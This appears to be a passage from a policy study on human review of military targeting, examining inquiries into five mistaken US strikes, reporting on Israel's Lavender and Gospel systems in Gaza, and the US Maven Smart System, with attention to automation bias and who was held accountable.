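Official inquiries into past mistakes come closer to real conditions than these experiments do, because they describe trained staffs that attacked the wrong target in combat or in conditions close to it. Five well-documented American cases predate current AI targeting software. In one, a computer had classified the target, and in the others people passed on bad information in ways that software could repeat. The records also show whom the authorities punished, which is relevant to the disagreement between Sparrow, who feared that nobody would take the blame, and Elish, who expected it to fall on the nearest operator.

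### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the crew first detected the aircraft just over seven minutes before the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers heard of it about four minutes before he decided, and he had less than a minute left to decide once it came within ten miles.

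The ship's radar and computer system, Aegis, recorded the flight accurately, but the crew made two errors. First, an operator picked up a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The signal may have come from a military plane on the ground, because the equipment did not follow a moving aircraft unless the operator re-aimed it by hand. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, another operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although that operator's own display would have shown it climbing.

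The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have caught the second error by glancing at his console, but he passed the report on unchecked. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything", and that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers had moved him to the seat beside his own, and a less experienced officer had taken over the post that normally provided a second check. Another officer warned that the plane might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. An editorial in the same paper, *Tragedy Without Blame*, noted that at least one other American ship nearby had read the same data correctly.

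Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft, though Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as overriding its correct identification of an airliner. The system showed the plane climbing, but the crew believed a colleague who said it was descending. A medical expert the investigators consulted suggested this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject or misperceive information that doesn't fit that expectation.

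General George Crist thought the false report might have changed the outcome. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably hadn't, because Rogers had to treat an unidentified aircraft approaching from Iran as hostile until something proved otherwise. If Crowe was right, a better check on the altitude wouldn't have saved the airliner, and the more serious fault was assuming by default that such aircraft were hostile. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance, which had labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy.

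The investigators recommended a letter of censure for one officer. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected even that, and he and Crowe put most of the blame on Iran.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Reviewers had about three weeks to check the target before the strike on the Chinese embassy. In mid-April 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, a CIA officer had the street address of a Yugoslav military supply directorate and needed its coordinates. The officer worked them out from maps, using a land navigation technique that gives only an approximate position, and picked a building some 300 metres from the directorate. The building was the embassy, and an American bomber hit it on 7 May, killing three people and wounding about 20.

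In the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the agency's director, George Tenet, explained to Congress how the error passed each check. Three meetings at the agency reviewed the nomination, and nobody asked how the officer had located the building. The target folder contained no warning that the position was uncertain. Military reviewers then compared the coordinates in the folder with a database into which an analyst had already entered them, so they matched. Staff also looked for protected sites nearby, but every database still listed the embassy at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away.

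This is close to the extreme case in the earlier calculation, where reviewers all miss the same errors and a second signature adds nothing. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, admitted that approving officers didn't normally question a target's position, but said in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999) that they would have done so here if the folder had stated the method. In the essay *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, an intelligence officer who served in that war adds that the staff was scrambling to meet its commander's demand for 2,000 targets. The officer compares the embassy bombing with the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

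An intelligence officer with no responsibility for the target nearly stopped the strike. The officer heard of the plan by chance, remembered that the directorate was a block away from the targeted building, and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. That evening the officer found information supporting the doubt, but left for a training course without managing to pass it on. Back at work on 7 May, the officer learned that the strike was set for that night and called again. The aircraft were already on their way, and the people in Naples thought the officer was saying that the building still belonged to the directorate. The officer had independent information but no authority to halt the strike, and the problem never reached a senior manager who might have had that authority.

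Tenet told Congress that the CIA wouldn't use stretched resources or time pressure as an excuse. The agency later dismissed one mid-level employee and warned or reprimanded six others, including a senior officer and four managers, as Swan (2000) reported in *CIA-EMBASSY*. A lawyer for one of them called the group scapegoats for a failed system. Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* (2001) describes a lawsuit in which another employee claimed that his boss could have prevented the strike by asking people who knew Belgrade. Tenet commended the officer who had raised doubts, according to The Independent.

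### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies what its radar detects. During the invasion of Iraq, US crews fired at 11 targets. Nine were enemy ballistic missiles. The other two were friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The aircraft's transponder didn't answer their query, probably because of a power fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains why they had little other information. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United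 States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture, and they hadn't received one set of transponder codes. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, covering types from all over the world and not just those Iraq had. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

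The army had known of the weakness. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but that nobody had added this to the crews' training. Crews practised routines and got good at them. Under the philosophers' conditions for blame, they had the power to refuse but lacked the knowledge to judge when they should. The general who commissioned Hawley's research had worried about operators' "lack of vigilance", but Hawley's team traced the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

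The crews also faced a base-rate problem like the one in the warehouse example. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine threatening missiles in the war's first month. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 4,500 as a threat, it would have produced about as many false alarms as there were threatening missiles. The system's designers had built it to work largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, in which most fast-moving objects would be hostile.

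The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators at US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and that nobody faced charges or discipline. The Patriot crews trusted incorrect information from their system, whereas the officers on the *Vincennes* ignored a correct display. An order to trust machines more, or less, would therefore have helped in one case and done harm in the other.

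### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

At 2:08 a.m. on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship began firing on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The intended target was a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. Investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later put the number at 42.

MSF had given the military the hospital's correct coordinates, and staff had entered them correctly on the no-strike list, according to US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. But the aircrew didn't have ready access to the list in flight. They had a physical description of the target that roughly matched the hospital. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters that November that the crew had sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing. The staff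 there had the list but didn't notice the match.

At 2:19, MSF staff began telling American officials that they were being shelled. This was a chance to stop the attack, but the message took 19 minutes to pass through several levels of command, and the firing stopped at about 2:38. People in the chain of command knew that the hospital was under attack well before the officer who could suspend the strike realised that the gunship was responsible. The duty of precaution requires suspending a strike in such a case.

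The investigation attributed the strike to human error and failures of procedure and equipment, and also cited fatigue. Campbell concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but not that they had committed a war crime, a label "typically reserved for intentional acts". That follows the narrower reading of intent and leaves little room for recklessness. Sixteen service members, including a general, received penalties ranging from counselling and retraining to reprimands and removal from command. Nobody was court-martialled, and the Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry, RFE/RL reported. US Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) describes the main technical remedy, loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off.

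### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and scores of Afghans at Kabul airport, analysts were watching for another attack. According to *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023), they had intelligence that it would involve a white Toyota Corolla. They saw a white Corolla stop at a suspected Islamic State compound and followed it for about eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. A US drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

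Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, attributed the Kabul drone strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias means reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. For example, the analysts took a package in the car for explosives. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reported that Said also thought the staff hadn't had enough time to reach sound conclusions. But more of the same surveillance might only have made the analysts surer. Said's first recommendation, to adopt procedures that counter confirmation bias, addresses that problem more directly.

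*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a much smaller incident, in which reports that agreed misled a platoon leader. Ramos was leading an American platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gunners confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two American soldiers. Ramos told his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Agreement between three reports is good evidence only if each report would probably have been different had the target been wrong.

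Said found no breach of the law in the Kabul strike and recommended no discipline. That December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, had told reporters that he was fully responsible for the strike, and he kept his post until he retired the following spring. His acceptance of responsibility was close to the "blank check" responsibility that Champagne and Tonkens proposed, but it lacked force because he faced no consequences.

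### Self-defence as a way around review

Only the Belgrade target went through the full series of reviews used in deliberate targeting. The *Vincennes* and Patriot crews fired to protect themselves, and the Kabul cell struck what it believed was an imminent threat to troops. Investigators called the Kunduz attack a "disproportional response to a threat that didn't exist", according to the Associated Press report in The Recorder (2016). A real threat justifies a shorter review, but allowing shorter reviews for threats also gives staff a reason to describe a target as a threat.

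In 2021 The New York Times reported on Talon Anvil, an American strike cell that directed much of the air war against Islamic State in Syria. People who had worked with the cell said that it often sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians. A planned strike needed surveillance and approval from higher up, but the cell could approve a strike itself within minutes if it said that it was defending allied ground troops. It stretched this definition of self-defence to cover strikes on people far from any fighting. An air force officer told the newspaper that by late 2018 the task force that ran the cell was citing self-defence for about 80% of its strikes.

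The newspaper also reported that one such strike, near the town of Baghuz in 2019, had killed dozens of civilians, and that a military lawyer had flagged it as a possible war crime. An army review in 2022 counted four civilians and 52 fighters among the dead and found no breach of the law. The two accounts differ mainly over who counted as a fighter. The reporting relies heavily on anonymous sources, but it describes a staff that routinely avoided review, which the inquiries into single accidents do not. Staff could avoid a rule requiring full review of every AI recommendation in the same way if the rule made an exception for urgent threats.

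### Whom the authorities punished

| Case | Time available | Faults found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | 7 minutes | Stress and misreported data, with most blame put on Iran | None |
| Belgrade | About 3 weeks | Wrong method, outdated databases, circular checks | One dismissal, six warnings or reprimands |
| Patriot (Tornado) | 1 minute | Software criteria, rules, training, communications, transponder | None |
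| Kunduz | 30 minutes in which to stop | Human error, rule-breaking, equipment failure | Administrative action against 16 people |
| Kabul | About 8 hours | Confirmation bias, poor communication | None |

Investigators found faulty procedures in all five cases. The authorities punished individuals in two of them and prosecuted nobody in any of the five. Such errors do sometimes lead to courts-martial. After American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people, the air force tried one officer from the radar plane monitoring the area, and the court acquitted him.

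These cases give Elish's prediction only limited support. The penalties for Belgrade and Kunduz reached managers and a general, and the bomber crew over Belgrade escaped blame because it had followed orders. The other three cases ended closer to what Sparrow feared, although mostly because of leniency towards people the authorities could identify. The software designers, trainers and commanders whose decisions Hawley traced don't appear to have faced any penalty.

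Following the rules seems to have protected people from punishment more than being right did. The Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement, while some of those involved in Kunduz had not. Belgrade doesn't quite fit this pattern because the CIA had no written procedures for its officers to break. If the pattern holds, an operator who approves a wrong AI nomination after reviewing it for the two minutes that the staff's procedure allows will probably escape punishment. That may be fair to the operator, but then somebody has to be accountable for setting the two-minute limit.

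The military has replied that honest error in war isn't misconduct. General Joseph Votel said the troops in Kunduz "were trying to do the right thing" (Bangor Daily News, 2016), and Said described the Kabul strike as "an honest mistake" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Crowe wrote that commanders in combat can't resolve every ambiguity before they act. The legal standard is similar, since it is based on the information they had at the time. Punishment can also make people conceal mistakes, which is one reason civil aviation keeps accident investigation separate from discipline.

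Hesitating to fire can also be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the navy relieved the captain of command for failing to defend his ship. Fourteen months later, Rogers's crew killed 290 civilians, and he stayed in command. Filler's hypothetical captain would lose her command over a collision that happened while she slept. Officers who compare these cases could reasonably conclude that firing wrongly is safer for their careers than failing to fire.

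Honest error is most convincing as a defense for people who had only seconds to decide. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that a drone strike is a complex analytic operation, unlike a checkpoint gunner shooting at a speeding car. Hamre made the most demanding version of the argument, saying that leaders can't prevent honest mistakes, but that if their systems allow or worsen such mistakes, they are "absolutely responsible for fixing them". By that standard, the record is mixed. The military changed how it handled no-strike lists after Kunduz, but the Defense Science Board was puzzled that no one had properly fixed the transponder system, whose poor performance was known from many training exercises. In none of the five cases is anyone known to have been penalized for leaving a known fault in place.

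### Strikes that the inquiries miss

Inquiries like these start from failures, so they can't show what share of errors a review process catches. Hamre said that the embassy was the only one of more than 900 targets in the Kosovo campaign that the staff had located in the wrong building. That one miss is consistent with reviewers having caught 99 out of 100 such errors or only one out of two. Intelligence officials said in USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999) that they had removed or changed targets on numerous occasions after finding a risk to civilians. Review evidently stopped some bad strikes, but nobody can calculate the share it stopped without a count of them.

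The known failures are also unusually visible. The victims at an embassy, on an airliner and in a hospital with foreign staff all had powerful people or organisations to speak for them. In Kabul, the military knew within hours that civilians had died, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). It didn't publicly acknowledge the deaths until mid-September, after reporters had investigated. A mistaken strike on an unknown family in a remote village may never be recorded.

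In most cases, too, the military was investigating itself. Its investigators still recorded embarrassing facts, such as that an adviser on the *Vincennes* never looked at his console, but their official conclusions seem less reliable than the facts they recorded. In the Tornado case, which two countries investigated, American officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder, while the British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors.

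The best evidence on ordinary strikes comes from more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from Iraq and Syria, which the New York Times obtained and published in 2021. Investigators had visited the site in one of these cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. None of the records included a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. The military attributed only 4% of the cases to misidentification. At the sites the newspaper's reporters visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The reporters didn't choose those sites at random, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. But an office that rarely speaks to witnesses will tend to miss this kind of error, because the drone footage that misled the analysts will often mislead the assessor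 too.

RAND, a research institute, reached a similar view in a January 2022 study that Congress had required. It found that officials hadn't consulted outside sources enough before rejecting reports of civilian deaths, and that too few staff worked full time on civilian harm. The Pentagon set up a programme to correct these problems later that year but has since cut it.

Inquiries as thorough as the one into the Kabul strike are therefore exceptional. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes that type of investigation as the military's most detailed. In May 2023, an American strike in Syria killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer, beside his sheep. Central Command first announced that it had hit a senior al-Qaeda figure, and it opened a full investigation only after doubts grew about his identity.

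## Reports on Israel's use of AI targeting systems in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have given some of the most detailed public accounts of people reviewing AI target nominations in a war. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed around 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. The Israeli military then struck 15,000 targets in Gaza in 35 days, by its own count, which +972 Magazine reported that November in *A mass assassination factory*. That is about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in its 11-day war in Gaza in 2021.

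### What Gospel and Lavender do

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites as targets. The Washington Post article *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) describes it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. They search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, and produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other possible targets. An analyst vets each one, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a store of targets ready to be struck. The military has other tools, including Fire Factory, which IEMed (2025) describes as speeding up the planning of air strikes.

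In an investigation for +972 and its partner Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported that the Lavender software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People familiar with the system told The Washington Post that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score. Someone still had to choose the score above which a person counted as a suspected militant.

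The military disputes this description. The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military used no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) partly supports the military's account. Sixteen soldiers and officials described Lavender to the newspaper as one of several databases that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses.

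But in a 2023 lecture that Abraham's outlets obtained on video, the head of a military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said staff rank the results and set a threshold. He may have meant a different system from Lavender, but his description is hard to reconcile with the military's claim to have no such system.

### From a score to a strike

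Abraham's sources described this process for targeting junior militants. Once a name passed the threshold, an intelligence officer listened to the person's voice to check that he was male. Staff then put the name into tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted a targeting officer when the man seemed to have entered his home. The officer marked the house for bombing, and staff checked the expected number of civilian deaths against a limit and chose a bomb.

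IDF (2024), a statement the military last updated in October 2026, describes a much fuller review. An analyst must independently examine the basis for any suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's conclusion. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal and other professional advice. Staff must weigh military advantage against civilian harm separately for each strike. Neither a Gospel suggestion nor a person's presence in Lavender can be the sole basis for an attack.

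The main disagreement is about what the first analyst does. If that analyst checks only the person's sex, every later officer relies on the software's score, even if all the approvals follow.

### Who gave each figure

The best-known figures about Lavender come from different people and describe different weeks.

| Claim | Who made it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Four of the six intelligence officers Abraham interviewed | The system's peak, early in the war |
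| About 10% of those it marked were wrong | Several of the six, citing a check by the military of several hundred names | About two weeks into the war |
| A review took about 20 seconds | One of the six, a senior officer called "B." who served in a target operation room | After that check |
| The only review was that the target was male | B. and other officers among the six; one person who spoke to The Washington Post | After the check; "at certain times" |
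| Being listed in Lavender was enough to confirm a militant | Three officers who spoke to Kingsley's team | The opening weeks |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilians could die for one junior militant | Two of the six, one for each number; a military order allowing 20 | The opening weeks; order dated 7 October |

The 20-second figure therefore comes from a single witness. The Guardian also published it, but its article was based on the same six interviews, according to the text reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System 'Lavender' to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*. The accounts differ on who the witness was. Abraham attributes both the figure and the remark that the machine did its work "coldly" to B, whereas the Guardian text on Ednews attributes the remark to one officer and the figure to "another Lavender user".

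The timing is also unclear. Abraham's sources said that the military approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But an officer called E. told +972 Magazine that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another source said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. was right, the shortest reviews began about when the mass strikes ended and may have led to fewer deaths than suggested by the figure of 37,000, which is the number of people Lavender marked rather than the number the military attacked.

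### What the 10% error rate measured

Intelligence staff checked a random sample by hand and found that 90% of the people in it were affiliated with Hamas. The sample was large enough to estimate the error rate, since with 300 names chance alone would move the result by only about three percentage points either way. At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 who were marked wrongly.

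The changing threshold is a bigger problem. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. The lower threshold added police officers and civil defence workers as targets. An error rate measured at one threshold will usually understate the error rate at a lower one.

The definition of a militant was also loose. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team had trained Lavender on data that included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. If the people checking the sample used the same definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants.

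The check also didn't establish who was carrying the phone on the night of a strike. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or some other man. Checking that the target was male couldn't catch these errors, however long the officer spent on it, so the officer's instructions were a more basic problem here than the 20 seconds the check took.

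### How many civilian deaths officers could accept

The evidence on civilian casualties is stronger because it includes written orders, which The New York Times verified with officers who knew their contents. Kingsley reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military's leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit had often been zero, sometimes five, and rarely ten or more. The following night, another order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and the leadership removed that cap two days later.

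From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat to Israeli troops. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all strikes this deadly, except those on the most senior commanders. B. remembered the limit changing sooner, falling from 15 to five after about a week and then rising again. He may have been describing instructions to his own operation room or misremembering.

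Abraham's sources said staff applied the limit to all junior militants, without the case-by-case weighing that the law requires. The military says it makes an individual assessment every time.

Even a careful assessment could be badly wrong, because estimates of how many civilians were present were often crude. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each. Officers then typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its surroundings. On 16 November 2023, Israel struck a house near Gaza City and said it had been aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If phone use had suggested that a quarter of the neighbourhood remained, this method would have produced an estimate of four people in the house. Two survivors told The New York Times that relatives had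 moved in, that 52 people were there, and that at least 42 died. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Officers had little chance to discover such errors afterwards. Eleven of the people involved in choosing targets told Kingsley's team that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed.

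### Whether reviews took seconds

In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues (2026) dispute the 20-second claim. They think the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under the rules of engagement. Their only source for this is Dwoskin's article in The Washington Post.

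That article partly supports them. In the war's early days, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the military's "target factory", and vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours, so a 20-second review wasn't the general practice. But according to the article, the military cut the human-derived intelligence needed to validate a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. One person thought it reasonable to halve the work during a war, but said the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work."

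At least eight officers also told Kingsley's team that the amount of checking varied by unit. Some units would confirm a person as a militant only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers described units where a Lavender listing was enough. The military denied that this was policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

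Senior commanders may not have been able to tell whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A former senior officer told The Washington Post that intelligence reports to commanders didn't show this. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but the commander saw only the conclusion.

Part of the dispute also comes from confusing two decisions. B. spent 20 seconds deciding whether to accept a person as a target, and said that permission to bomb then depended on examining the expected civilian harm. Kahn and colleagues are therefore right to doubt that officers generally had only seconds to decide on a whole strike. But their explanation is compatible with B.'s account. He could spend only 20 seconds on a name because his superiors had accepted a 10% error rate.

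### What the testimony can establish

Anonymous testimony can show that a practice existed. Several officers admitted things that reflect badly on them, which they are less likely to have invented. One told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking software "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. The officers also had good reason to withhold their names. According to The Washington Post, describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

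The testimony can't show how common a practice was, because reporters heard only from people willing to talk, and the same officer may have spoken to more than one newspaper. Fortune (2024) said it couldn't verify what Abraham's sources had told him. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, argued that outsiders can't fully judge such claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. The military's own statements explain what analysts must do but give no review times, rejection rates or error rates.

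Later reporting has added more about the scale of AI use than about review. An Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025) found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the war. Abraham's sources mainly described a period months earlier, so their accounts may not fit the later one. In 2026, during fighting with Iran and in Lebanon, an Israeli colonel said that everyone now has "the same system with the same data", according to Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*. Sharing a system and data helps units coordinate, but it could also lead several reviewers to make the same error.

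In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named militants as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. The military disputed the figures. Even if they are right, they can't be used to calculate Lavender's error rate, because they don't separate people attacked by mistake from people who died beside an intended target.

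### Three explanations of weak review

Where reviews were weak, operators may have trusted the system too much, commanders may have set permissive rules, or the demand for targets may have exceeded what staff could properly review. Different people would be responsible in each case.

Some of B.'s remarks suggest that he trusted the system too much. He had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and he said the machine's coldness "made it easier". This resembles Cummings's warning that software can act as a moral buffer. But B. also knew the error rate and said that he had "zero added value as a human". An officer who knows a system is often wrong, and passes its results because his superiors tell him to, isn't showing automation bias. The commanders who approved Lavender's lists based on one sample may have been more overconfident than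 he was.

There is better evidence that commanders set permissive rules. The casualty limits were in written orders. Abraham's sources said they were told to treat Lavender's classification of a person essentially as an order, without looking at the raw intelligence. Commanders also accepted imprecision in the strikes they reviewed most closely. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that officers had located Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, with an AI audio tool that gave only the approximate area of his calls. The strike killed him and, by Airwars' estimate, at least 125 other people. Strikes expected to endanger more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or political leaders, so a hurried junior analyst can't explain those strikes. However, no published order limits analysts to checking a target's sex, and the differences between units suggest that local commanders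 set some of the rules, or let them lapse.

There is also good evidence of pressure to produce targets. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the military had created a targeting directorate of hundreds of people to build up a bank of targets before any war. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that with AI it produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. In 2023, the air force used up much of the bank within days, according to 11 officers and officials. Five officers said that many intelligence staff were encouraged to propose a set number of targets each day. Someone who had worked in the directorate told +972 that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

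Yet a shortage of reviewers doesn't explain everything. Three hundred people working eight hours a day could have spent two hours on each of 37,000 names in about a month, if they had done nothing else. And when the pace slowed, staff in these accounts lowered the threshold or added names to find more people to attack, instead of checking existing names more carefully. This suggests that commanders' rules and priorities mattered more than the number of staff, although the accounts come from only two officers.

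Investigators could test this if they had the military's dated orders, daily counts of nominations, and logs of how long analysts spent on each nomination and how many they rejected. If reviews became shorter when an order changed but the workload didn't, the rules would be the likely cause. If reviews were shorter on busy days than on quiet ones under the same orders, a lack of staff would be the more likely cause. If analysts with enough time and full permission to check still approved people despite raw intelligence that plainly cleared them, they were probably trusting the software too much. In December 2024, a panel appointed by the military's chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes, Kingsley reported. By then, the military was known to have dismissed two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and nobody had been charged.

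## Reports on the United States' Maven Smart System

Israeli officers told reporters how they had reviewed targets, but few of the people who check the targets that the United States' Maven Smart System nominates have described that work. US officials have announced how many targets US forces struck with the system's help and how much time it saved.

Maven began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have computers sift the drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir then became the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System, a decision support system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the system had more than 50,000 users (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026).

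### What the software does for an operator

Maven's main function is to combine information on one map. At Central Command in 2024 it drew on 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. These can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Image-recognition models now search the images and draw a yellow box around each potential target.

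In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, an operator selects one of these boxes and Maven proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result on the same system. Analysts can also confirm or correct the software's labels.

The software also handles strike approvals. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a version that sends strike requests up the chain of command and afterwards stores the damage assessment. The system can restrict what each user sees by role and clearance, so what a lawyer or commander can check depends partly on its configuration.

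This could improve review, since a commander who once had only a summary and a still image might now open the drone video behind them. It could also make review worse. Stanley praises Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the forward operator to the president, but if all the reviewers look at the same combined picture, they will tend to miss the same errors, as in the earlier example of several people reading one folder.

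Maven has used a built-in language model, Anthropic's Claude. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an interface that helps coordinate Maven's other models and does not itself recommend targets. A source told The Independent that Claude helps staff get through intelligence reports faster and that choosing targets is a human job. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reports that Maven suggested targets for the Iran campaign, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. These reports may not conflict, because the Post attributes the suggestions to Maven as a whole.

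Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, goes further, writing that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them, and get a new list within minutes of a strike. Even if Claude only summarises reports and helps assemble the list, it affects what a commander looks at first, and an error in a summary will mislead any reviewer who doesn't open the original report. The Pentagon began replacing Claude after a contract dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, so another company's model may now do this work.

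### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The best-known figure for Maven's effect on staffing comes from Probasco's study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

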